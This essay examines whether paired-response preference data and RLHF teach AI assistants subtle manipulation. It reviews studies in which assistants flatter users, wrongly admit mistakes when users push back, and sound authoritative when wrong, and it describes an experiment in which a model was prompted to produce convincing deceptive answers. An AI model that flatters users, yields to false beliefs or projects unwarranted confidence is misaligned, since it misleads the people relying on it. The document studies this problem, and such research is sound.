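# Why paired-response preference data may reward subtle manipulation

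## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Preference data record which answer a rater judged better. In the paired form, the rater (a person or an AI model) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train AI assistants. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people are likely to prefer.

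People can prefer an answer because it is better, but also because it praises them, sounds confident or has a warm tone. These surface cues can sway a judgment without improving the answer. If training teaches an assistant to use them, it may influence users in ways they do not notice, even though no developer intended this. Experiments are needed to determine how much this happens, and how to interpret them depends on how a choice between answers changes the model and on what counts as manipulation.

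### From two answers to one label

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they plan to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, expecting a 30% yearly return, and asks for an opinion. The developer draws two answers from the model in training, which researchers call the policy. They treat the policy as a probability distribution over possible answers, so two draws for the same prompt can differ a good deal. In the warm answer, the assistant congratulates the user on backing a friend, calls the plan excellent, and says that at 30% a year the savings will double in under three years. In the questioning answer, the assistant asks where the 30% figure comes from, warns that a new restaurant may pay its investors nothing for years, and suggests working out how much the user could afford to lose.

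A rater now picks one of the two answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents the resulting record as a prompt, two answers and a label for the winner. The record doesn't include the rater's reasons, so a rater who chose an answer for its friendly tone and one who chose it because they think restaurants are a good investment leave the same record.

Some early projects had raters rank whole groups of answers, some collected scores as well as rankings, and some showed just two answers, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). Developers then often reduce the result to a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one, which can discard even the strength of the preference. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale, running from a strong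 preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, which the developers reduced to a binary signal for training. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. If both answers about the restaurant had accepted the 30% figure, one of them would still have entered the dataset as the chosen answer.

Asking raters to choose between two answers, instead of scoring each on a fixed scale (absolute scoring), is partly a practical decision. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. In some domains, they found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. Contractors took three to five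 seconds to answer the average query, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had an obvious formula. Comparisons also reduce the effect of differences in how raters score, because a generous rater and a strict one can give very different scores and still agree about which answer is better.

These are good reasons, but they have no bearing on whether comparing two answers makes a rater easier or harder to charm, because a clip of a robot can't flatter the person rating it.

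Developers can also collect scores first and build pairs from them afterwards. Lambert describes this for the UltraFeedback dataset, where the highest-rated answer is matched with a lower-rated one. A model trained on pairs may therefore have learned from raters who never saw pairs. If the paired format does any harm of its own, the harm comes from what the rater saw when judging.

### From labels to scores

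Human raters cannot read every answer a policy produces during training. Christiano and colleagues judged direct human feedback too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on the raters' choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores with picks. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

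probability that a rater prefers A = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

where exp(*a*) means the number 2.718 raised to the power *a*. Equal scores give even odds. Let the warm answer score 1.5 and the questioning answer 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or a 73% chance that a rater prefers the warm answer. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give 73% again, because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. It follows that no particular score means "acceptable". An answer can sit at the top of the table because the rest were worse.

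Fitting uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters pick the warm answer, the best-fitting gap is about 1 in its favour, whether their reasons were good or poor. In practice, a reward model learns from many prompts at once, with few labels on each, so it learns which features of an answer tend to go with being picked. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, lists what the single score has to reflect, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, and the rater's own psychology and culture. A developer can't tell from the score how much of it came from honesty and how much from tone.

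Random labeling errors weaken a measured preference without changing which answer it favors. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, and they model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. If a fifth of the labels on the restaurant pair came from coin flips, the warm answer's 73% would fall to about 68%, and the fitted gap from 1 to about 0.78. But if most raters share a liking for confident wording, their labels consistently favor it, and more labels from similar raters will fix that bias more firmly in the reward model.

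### From scores to a changed model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from the policy, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Direct preference optimisation, a later alternative, updates the policy from the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

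*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full training sequence for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. Contractors first wrote example answers, which gave the developers a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked model outputs for a set of 33,000 prompts, and the developers fitted a reward model to the rankings. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, with the reward model replacing the raters.

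The training worked by most measures. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The contractors' demonstrations may explain part of that drop. Still, training on preferences does not have to make a model less accurate in order to make it more appealing, and any argument that it rewards manipulation has to be consistent with results like these.

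### Hired raters and users

The InstructGPT raters were 40 contractors whom OpenAI chose partly through a screening test. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the person who wanted the answer was usually not the person who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

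The effect of flattery may depend on whether the rater is hired or is the user who asked the question. Praise for the restaurant plan should appeal less to a hired rater, who has no savings in the restaurant and is not the one being praised. But a hired rater also doesn't know the user's finances and will never learn how the restaurant did, so confident wording might work on them as well as it works on anyone. Users who judge answers to their own questions know their circumstances, but they have also partly made up their minds and are the ones being complimented.

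Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models, while consumer applications also show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Depending on the application, these users' choices may train later models or only help evaluate them. The roles of worker and user can also overlap. In Anthropic's early interface, hired workers held the conversation themselves and then chose between two replies to their own messages.

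Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, an open question inspired by the researcher John Schulman. Separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising users beyond what the facts or their interests justify. But it would make long conversations hard to collect, because somebody has to keep talking to the model in real time. Outsiders can seldom check what a developer decided. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

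### When influence becomes manipulation

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Its examples of everyday tactics include charming a person into wanting to please and exaggerating the advantages of a choice. The warm answer about the restaurant comes close to both.

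Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set out four considerations: whether training gives the system an incentive to influence people, whether the system has intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They think manipulation probably has to be covert. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously weighs, and manipulation, which often hides its aim or uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past scrutiny.

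The encyclopedia includes the objection that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they happen in plain view. This is a fair objection to covertness as a general theory of manipulation, but it is weaker for a single written answer, where there is little opportunity to nag.

Whether a definition of manipulation should require intent is harder to settle. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They argue that a definition without intent would be too broad, because it would count a system as manipulative if it stumbled once on a covert and harmful act while trying things out in training. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also treats intent as useful for distinguishing chance from a systematic pattern. But Carroll and colleagues concede that researchers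 have no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system.

Human cases suggest that the requirement of intent may be too strong. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that a person can manipulate just by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how. It also gives Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. The encyclopedia then describes a case much closer to RLHF, in which an algorithm tries out versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or votes. The algorithm could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates, others that only a being with intentions can, and others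 that it manipulates in a looser sense.

Requiring intent seems to add more difficulty than benefit when judging training data, because the user's savings are equally at risk whether or not anything inside the model resembled a plan. An experimenter can address the real concern about one-off accidents by checking whether the behaviour recurs. A workable definition therefore requires covertness but not intent, under which manipulation is influence on beliefs or choices that works by bypassing a person's reasoning and that the person does not recognise.

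Under this definition, no surface cue is manipulative in itself. The encyclopedia gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which are not obviously manipulative even when viewers learn nothing new from them. It also includes a test from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who held that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of the standards proper to them. An emotion falls short, for instance, when it does not suit the situation.

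If the user had gone through the restaurant's accounts before writing, an answer could properly praise that, and the user would learn that the habit is worth keeping. But if an answer praises the whole plan when nobody has checked the 30% figure, the user will wrongly believe they got the assessment they asked for.

Confidence is useful when the evidence supports it. An assistant should state without hedging that money growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, because that is simple arithmetic. But it is a guess that this restaurant will pay 30%. Readers reasonably treat a sure tone as a sign of knowledge, and the warm answer makes the guess seem as certain as the arithmetic. This can mislead even if every statement about the doubling is true. Carroll and colleagues illustrate how true statements can mislead with the example of a person who tries to keep someone off a plane by telling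 them about real recent crashes. They also suggest that authoritative language may fool human labelers into approving wrong answers. This is a possible explanation, not an experimental result, for why language models so often sound authoritative when wrong.

A warm tone can help the user by making an unwelcome question about money easier to hear, and the answer that questions the user would be no worse if it were friendlier. Warmth becomes manipulative when the good feeling persuades the user where reasons should, for example when talk of loyalty to a friend makes it seem mean to ask about the accounts.

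Sycophancy can occur without manipulation, as when a user sees through a compliment and ignores it. In most experiments, agreement, praise or a rater's choice is far easier to measure than whether anyone noticed the influence, so a finding of sycophancy needs further evidence before it supports a claim of manipulation.

### Three claims to test

The criticism of paired preference data combines three claims. One is that raters favour the cues, picking answers like the warm one more often than their quality warrants. To show this, an experiment has to hold quality constant or measure it separately, since the restaurant answers differ in substance as well as tone.

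Another claim is that seeing the two answers together makes a rater favour the warm one more than separate scores would imply. The opposite could be true, because the questioning answer draws attention to a 30% figure that someone reading only the warm answer might not have questioned.

The last claim is that training turns a slight lean among raters into a strong habit in the policy. How strong the habit becomes depends on how hard the developer optimises for the score. Raters could favour the cues, and training could amplify that preference, even if the paired format made no difference. In that case, switching to absolute scoring would not reduce the problem.

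## Agreement with the user in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) was the first detailed study of whether paired preference data favour answers that agree with the user. Most of the work took place at Anthropic, so the researchers could study both a published set of the company's comparisons and the reward model that helped train Claude 2, its assistant at the time.

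"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, the feedback was more positive if they said they liked the text and more negative if they said they disliked it, although the text was the same. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the five, at 42%. Suggesting a wrong answer could lower accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user admitted to being unsure. The assistants could also identify who wrote 15 famous poems, but when a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, they often analysed it as hers.

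All five assistants had learned from human feedback, and there was no similar assistant trained without it for comparison. The tests therefore showed that the assistants were sycophantic but did not identify the cause. Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the feedback.

### Features that predicted the raters' choices

The comparisons come from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022. The raters were hired workers who judged replies to their own messages, so an answer that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater.

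Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each. Each of the 24 questions covered one property, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or funnier, and allowed a tie. Sharma and colleagues merged two questions that were hard to separate statistically, one about agreement with views the user had stated and one about agreement with views the user had only implied, which left 23 features in the main results.

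A logistic regression then predicted the rater's pick from GPT-4's labels:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …)))

Each *f* is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 for a tie. Each *w* is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that the difference between the two scores is now a sum over named features. In effect, Sharma and colleagues fitted a very small reward model that a person can understand by reading its weights. They used Bayesian regression, which here means they first assumed that each weight was probably near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then updated that assumption using the data.

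The small model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%. The features therefore account for almost everything the larger model could predict, although both models were wrong on more than a quarter of pairs.

With everything else equal, having more of any single feature changed the probability of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. In Bradley-Terry terms, that is a score difference of about 0.24, compared with the difference of 1 that gave the warm restaurant answer a 73% chance of being preferred. But small effects can add up, and an answer with three advantages of that size would be preferred 67% of the time.

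Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the most predictive features. It stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues refitted the model six times, each time leaving out a different sixth of the data, and when they left out other features one at a time. In some of these checks, raters' choices depended more on how authoritative an answer was, which the question given to GPT-4 described as confident, commanding or forceful, possibly at the expense of nuance. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. Empathy was another of the features, but Sharma and colleagues do not single it out in their discussion, and its effect was also at most about 6 points.

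"Everything else equal" includes truthfulness, so the weight on agreement describes how much raters preferred the answer that agreed with the user when GPT-4 rated both answers equally true. If one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it, the weights for agreement and truthfulness favor different answers, and the regression does not test whether raters' choices follow the weights in such cases.

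Another problem with the feature is that GPT-4's questions group preferences, biases and beliefs together. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, a vegetarian recipe matches the user's preferences better than one with chicken, and a rater who picks it has not rewarded sycophancy. In the restaurant example, an answer could get the same label by respecting the user's wish to help a friend or by accepting the 30% return. Some of the weight on agreement must come from ordinary good service, and we can't tell from the study how much.

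The use of GPT-4 as labeller is a smaller worry, because Sharma and colleagues checked its labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2. But a model can usually see from the text whether an answer agrees with the user, while judging whether it is true takes outside knowledge. If GPT-4 made more mistakes about truth than about agreement, the regression would understate how much raters cared about truth, because random errors in a label shrink the weight a regression gives it.

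### Persuasive answers to users with false beliefs

In a second experiment, agreeing with the user conflicted with being truthful. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, and a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user stated one of these misconceptions and asked for a comment.

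The researchers sorted the claims into eight levels of difficulty, based on Claude 2's estimate of the probability that each claim was true. "Heat and temperature are the same thing" is in the easiest level, and "the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational" is in the hardest. The scale is relative, because Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true.

Sharma and colleagues generated the sycophantic answers by telling a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness to deceive people with convincing arguments, in a way that was subtle and hard to detect. For each misconception, they used best-of-N sampling, drawing 4,096 answers and keeping the one scored highest by the reward model used to train that version. The same version of Claude wrote the corrections when told to refute the belief, but the researchers describe the selection step only for the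 deceptive answers. They also wrote a few bare denials themselves, such as "I don't think that's right."

The Claude 2 reward model scored the deceptive answer above the bare denial 95% of the time. The deceptive answer usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The 95% figure is weak evidence about sycophancy because it compares a full paragraph of argument with one short sentence, and a reward model that favours detail would prefer the paragraph whichever side it took. The 45% figure is a fairer test because both answers give reasons. But the deceptive answer scored highest of 4,096 on a reward model from the same company, and that model may share some of the Claude 2 reward model's preferences. An ordinary sycophantic answer would probably have done worse.

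For the human version, five crowdworkers judged each pair of a deceptive answer and an explained correction, making 1,330 judgments in all. With minimal instructions, the workers read the prompt and both answers and said which answer was better, without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

These crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs, a separation that Sharma and colleagues expected to make the feedback more reliable. Nobody was flattering the workers or agreeing with them, so when they picked the deceptive answer, it was most likely because they couldn't tell it was wrong. The HH-RLHF workers were judging replies to their own messages and could have favoured agreement for quite different reasons.

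Some of those picks may not have been mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of their misconceptions might be true, and the hardest level includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a careful person could defend. Doubtful items like this would make raters look less reliable than they are on the hardest level, where the paper's results are worst.

This experiment comes closer to manipulation than any other in the paper. The deceptive answers were meant to persuade without being recognised as deceptive, and some raters chose them. But the researchers had prompted the model to deceive. Sharma and colleagues defend the design as a stand-in for a future model that is both highly capable and sycophantic. That is a reasonable way to test whether raters would catch such a model, but it doesn't test whether training on their choices would create one.

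### Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues tested what the reward model encouraged by measuring sycophancy as they selected or trained for higher scores. In best-of-N sampling, they used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 answers per prompt from the helpful-only Claude 1.3. They also measured sycophancy at points during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and during that of an older 52-billion-parameter assistant trained against a different reward model.

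| Form of sycophancy | Best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model | Reinforcement learning of Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning of the older assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback that follows the user's liking for a text | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answers that follow the user's suggestion | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Repeating the user's mistake about a poem's author | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

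Biased feedback was the only form of sycophancy that rose every time. Models repeated a user's mistake about a poem less often under best-of-N and more often under reinforcement learning, even though both used the Claude 2 reward model. Whether a reward model increases or decreases sycophancy evidently also depends on the starting model, the prompts and the optimisation method. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises formal work by Shapira and colleagues in which the direction depends on how endorsement of the user and the learned reward vary together across the answers the starting model tends to give.

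Sharma and colleagues also tested the Claude 2 reward model with extra text before each conversation, in which a user asks for accurate answers that ignore the user's own opinions and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N sampling with this added text consistently produced less sycophancy than best-of-N with the original reward model. The samples therefore included less sycophantic answers that the original reward model scored below more sycophantic ones.

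The same gap appeared when the answers came from the model told to deceive. Using the Claude 2 reward model to select among 4,096 answers made the selected answers more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of them were still sycophantic. A perfect selector, which always took a truthful answer if there was one, would have reduced that to about 25%.

This finding is more modest than the paper's reputation suggests. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preference judgments likely contribute to sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites them as evidence that human annotators "systematically reward sycophantic responses". That claim is hard to reconcile with their results, because raters mostly chose the corrections and the dataset also rewarded truthfulness.

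Sharma and colleagues also noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and suggested that earlier training had contributed. They added that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed up the point about earlier training in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three sycophancy benchmarks to test three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase was on a test of agreement with users' political and philosophical opinions, where Tülu 3 agreed 72% of the time before any assistant training, 85% after learning from example answers, and 92% after preference training. On a test where users push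 back against correct answers, preference training reduced the same model's sycophancy from 51% to 45%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role. That seems right for these three models, but they learned from preferences through direct preference optimisation or a closely related method, and harder optimisation against a separate reward model could have a different effect. The raters' taste for agreement could also have entered earlier, through the example answers, if developers took some of them from older assistants trained on preferences.

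### Later audits of preference datasets

The answers in HH-RLHF came from models that now look primitive, and Sharma and colleagues tested only features they had chosen in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derived the features from the data instead. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other for each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder is a small neural network that describes each pair using only a few of its 32 features. A language model then examined pairs where a feature was strong and described that feature in words. A regression estimated how each feature affected raters' choices, holding length constant because raters often favour longer answers.

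Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. On HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often, and answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question won 7 points more often. These results fit the weight on authoritative answers in the earlier study. The method produced no feature for agreeing with the user. The feature closest to simple warmth, expressing affirmation or good wishes, had no significant effect, and raters favoured substantive advice over brief, enthusiastic affirmation by 6 points.

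The method was poorly suited to detecting agreement with the user, so this result is weak evidence of a failure to replicate. Its features come from the answers without the user's message, and an answer often doesn't show what the user believed. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers. On HH-RLHF, their features achieved only 30% of a full reward model's improvement over chance, the widest gap among the five datasets they compare in most detail. Taking into account how the answers related to the prompt improved prediction on this dataset, so the raters' preferences depended partly on how the reply fit the message, as a preference for sycophancy would.

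The clearer result is how much the datasets differ. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences. Raters in Community Alignment, a dataset Meta researchers helped build with annotators from five countries, marked such answers down and showed a 12-point preference for optimistic answers that left out critique. A finding about Anthropic's workers in 2022 may therefore not hold for other groups.

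The earlier feature had a problem, because agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, then rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgments on about 92% of test items. The researchers audited HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between answers from different models.

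The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

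The overall lean toward agreeable answers in HH-RLHF is about what the 2023 study would suggest. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 59% of pairs, close to the 56% at the top of the earlier range, although the new figure is not adjusted for other differences between the answers.

The lean towards agreement in HH-RLHF is less alarming when broken down by claim. Much of it comes from valid claims, where the agreeable answer may have won because it was correct. It nearly disappears for moral claims that the grader judged invalid, and it falls from 12.5 points when the stakes are low to 2.9 when they are high. Chatbot Arena is more worrying. Its voters favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly on invalid moral claims, and their lean grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points to 16.3. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so a voter who has just described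 a quarrel with a relative can pick the answer that takes their side.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But they also note that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. Movva and colleagues worry similarly that a model trained on comparisons that vague answers lose may learn to avoid admitting doubt even when doubt is justified. Neither audit involved training a model to test whether it would overgeneralise about agreement.

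The tiny lean towards agreement in Community Alignment is due at least partly to the answers, rather than to how the preferences were collected. One model wrote all the answers, prompted to produce four replies with diverse values, and Movva and colleagues found that they differ mainly in topic and content. In 70% of pairs, neither answer was more agreeable than the other. In the remaining pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable answer only 52% of the time, so the raters or their instructions may also have mattered. The raters, prompts and models all differ between the three datasets, so the smaller lean can't be attributed to any one of them. Every judgment in these datasets is a comparison, so the audits can't show whether the same raters would have leaned less towards agreement if they had seen one answer at a time.

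## Confident wording and missed factual errors

Raters in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons also tended to prefer authoritative answers, but those comparisons can't show whether raters liked the tone itself or what authoritative answers tend to contain. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately varied the tone and counted the errors people missed.

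### Assertive and cautious answers to the same kinds of request

The researchers gave five language models three kinds of task: summarising a news article, writing a product description, and explaining how to do something, such as making sloe gin. They added instructions to some requests. One was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if the model knew the topic well. Another was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more were to use simple language and to use complex language. Crowdworkers saw the requests and the answers, but not these instructions.

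The models produced 1,500 answers, and crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations. Three separate groups of workers scored quality from 1 to 5, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was, so no one who rated assertiveness also looked for errors. Hosking and colleagues themselves checked 300 of the answers to estimate how many errors there really were.

The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

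| Hidden instruction about tone | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

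Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for each pair of answers, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that a pair took less than three minutes, so they can't have looked up much. When answers were assertive, they also marked only 2.6% as misrepresenting the request itself, while the researchers found this error in 19.3%. Workers could have caught those errors by rereading the text on the screen, so a lack of outside knowledge can't fully explain what they missed.

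The researchers' own figures each cover only about 50 or 60 answers (24.6% matches 14 errors in 57 answers, and 12.5% matches 6 in 48), too few to be sure that the assertive instruction made the models less accurate. But the crowdworkers' figures come from the full set of answers. Even if the true error rate had been the same for every tone, crowdworkers would still have marked three times as many errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones.

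An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how this happens. Hosking and colleagues showed some workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the mismatch did not make it any less true. A general impression of an answer seems to affect judgments that should be independent of it. Overall scores also followed the marked errors more closely when workers marked errors before giving the score.

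### What the correlation with quality leaves open

Quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but this does not establish the cause. A confident tone may have raised the scores, good answers may have seemed more assertive, or something else, such as detail, may have raised both.

The link between assertiveness and quality scores could plausibly reflect real differences in quality, for two reasons. First, workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a better answer is usually more persuasive. Second, the cautious instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Asked for a sloe gin recipe under this instruction, one model wrote that it knew little about the subject and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Refusals also rose from 3.5% to 24%. Workers who gave such answers low scores were judging them correctly. The assertive instruction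 raised quality scores only slightly.

How the workers scored answers matters more for the argument about paired comparisons. They saw two answers at a time and gave each its own score from 1 to 5 and its own list of errors, without choosing between them. Hosking and colleagues based this on earlier research in which raters agreed with each other most when they saw several outputs and scored each one.

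This is a bias in human judgment, and it appeared without anyone having to choose the better answer. But raters always saw a second answer, so the scoring wasn't purely absolute, and the study can't show whether having to choose would have made the bias worse.

### Why people take confidence as a sign of knowledge

Psychologists call this habit the confidence heuristic. As Thomas and McFadyen first proposed it, people express more confidence when they know more, and listeners give more weight to whoever sounds surer. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested both claims together in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. Pairs of students had to agree on which of two shapes was closer in size to a target, and both earned the most if they agreed on the right one. One student in each pair had a clear clue and the other had almost none. The student with the clear clue was more confident and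 got their way in 86% of trials, compared with 8% for the other student. The effects were similar in a further experiment where students could only exchange typed messages, which is how most people use an AI assistant.

Following the more confident person was sensible here because both students wanted the right answer and their confidence depended on the evidence. Pulford and colleagues give a used-car dealer as a case where following confidence isn't sensible. The dealer may know more about the car than the customer, but gains from sounding sure whatever condition the car is in.

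People don't always adjust for overconfidence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, one whose confidence roughly matched the outcomes and one who was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to judge that adviser more knowledgeable.

Whether people benefit from overconfidence depends on how easily others can find out if they were right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had 377 people, mostly students, estimate strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. When participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, how far they followed it depended on its accuracy, and they gave the worst ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Without that feedback, they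 moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's, regardless of whether the adviser was right.

In another condition, participants could give up a lottery ticket to get feedback. They did so an average of 1.58 times out of five opportunities with an unsure adviser and 0.63 times with a confident one. Confidence therefore made the advice more persuasive and people less likely to check it.

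Hired raters seldom learn whether the answer they preferred was correct, and checking takes time. Many also judge subjects they know little about, and *Own and others' confidence in social information use* found that other people's confidence has the most influence on those who are least sure of themselves.

Training on their judgments can then break the connection between confidence and knowledge that made the heuristic useful. Suppose an assistant gets 60 of 100 hard questions right. It sounds sure in 48 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so an answer that sounds sure has an 80% chance of being right. Raters reward the sure tone whether or not the answer is right, and after training the assistant sounds sure in 95% of both right and wrong answers. An answer that sounds sure now has a 60% chance of being right, the same as the assistant's overall accuracy. A reader who still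 assumes 80% will trust too many wrong answers.

Users can discount an assistant's tone less easily than a car dealer's pitch. The dealer's motive is obvious, but the assistant's tone was shaped by strangers' ratings that users never saw. If the tone persuades users where evidence should, and they don't notice, that counts as manipulation.

### Doubt in preference data and reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a preference for confident wording in four datasets of paired comparisons, including Anthropic's. They counted phrases that expressed certainty, such as "I'm sure", and phrases that expressed doubt. Contrary to their expectation, expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Expressions of doubt were also more common in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%).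 When one answer in a pair expressed doubt and the other certainty, raters preferred the doubtful answer 8% less often. They also preferred doubtful answers less often than plain statements, by the same margin.

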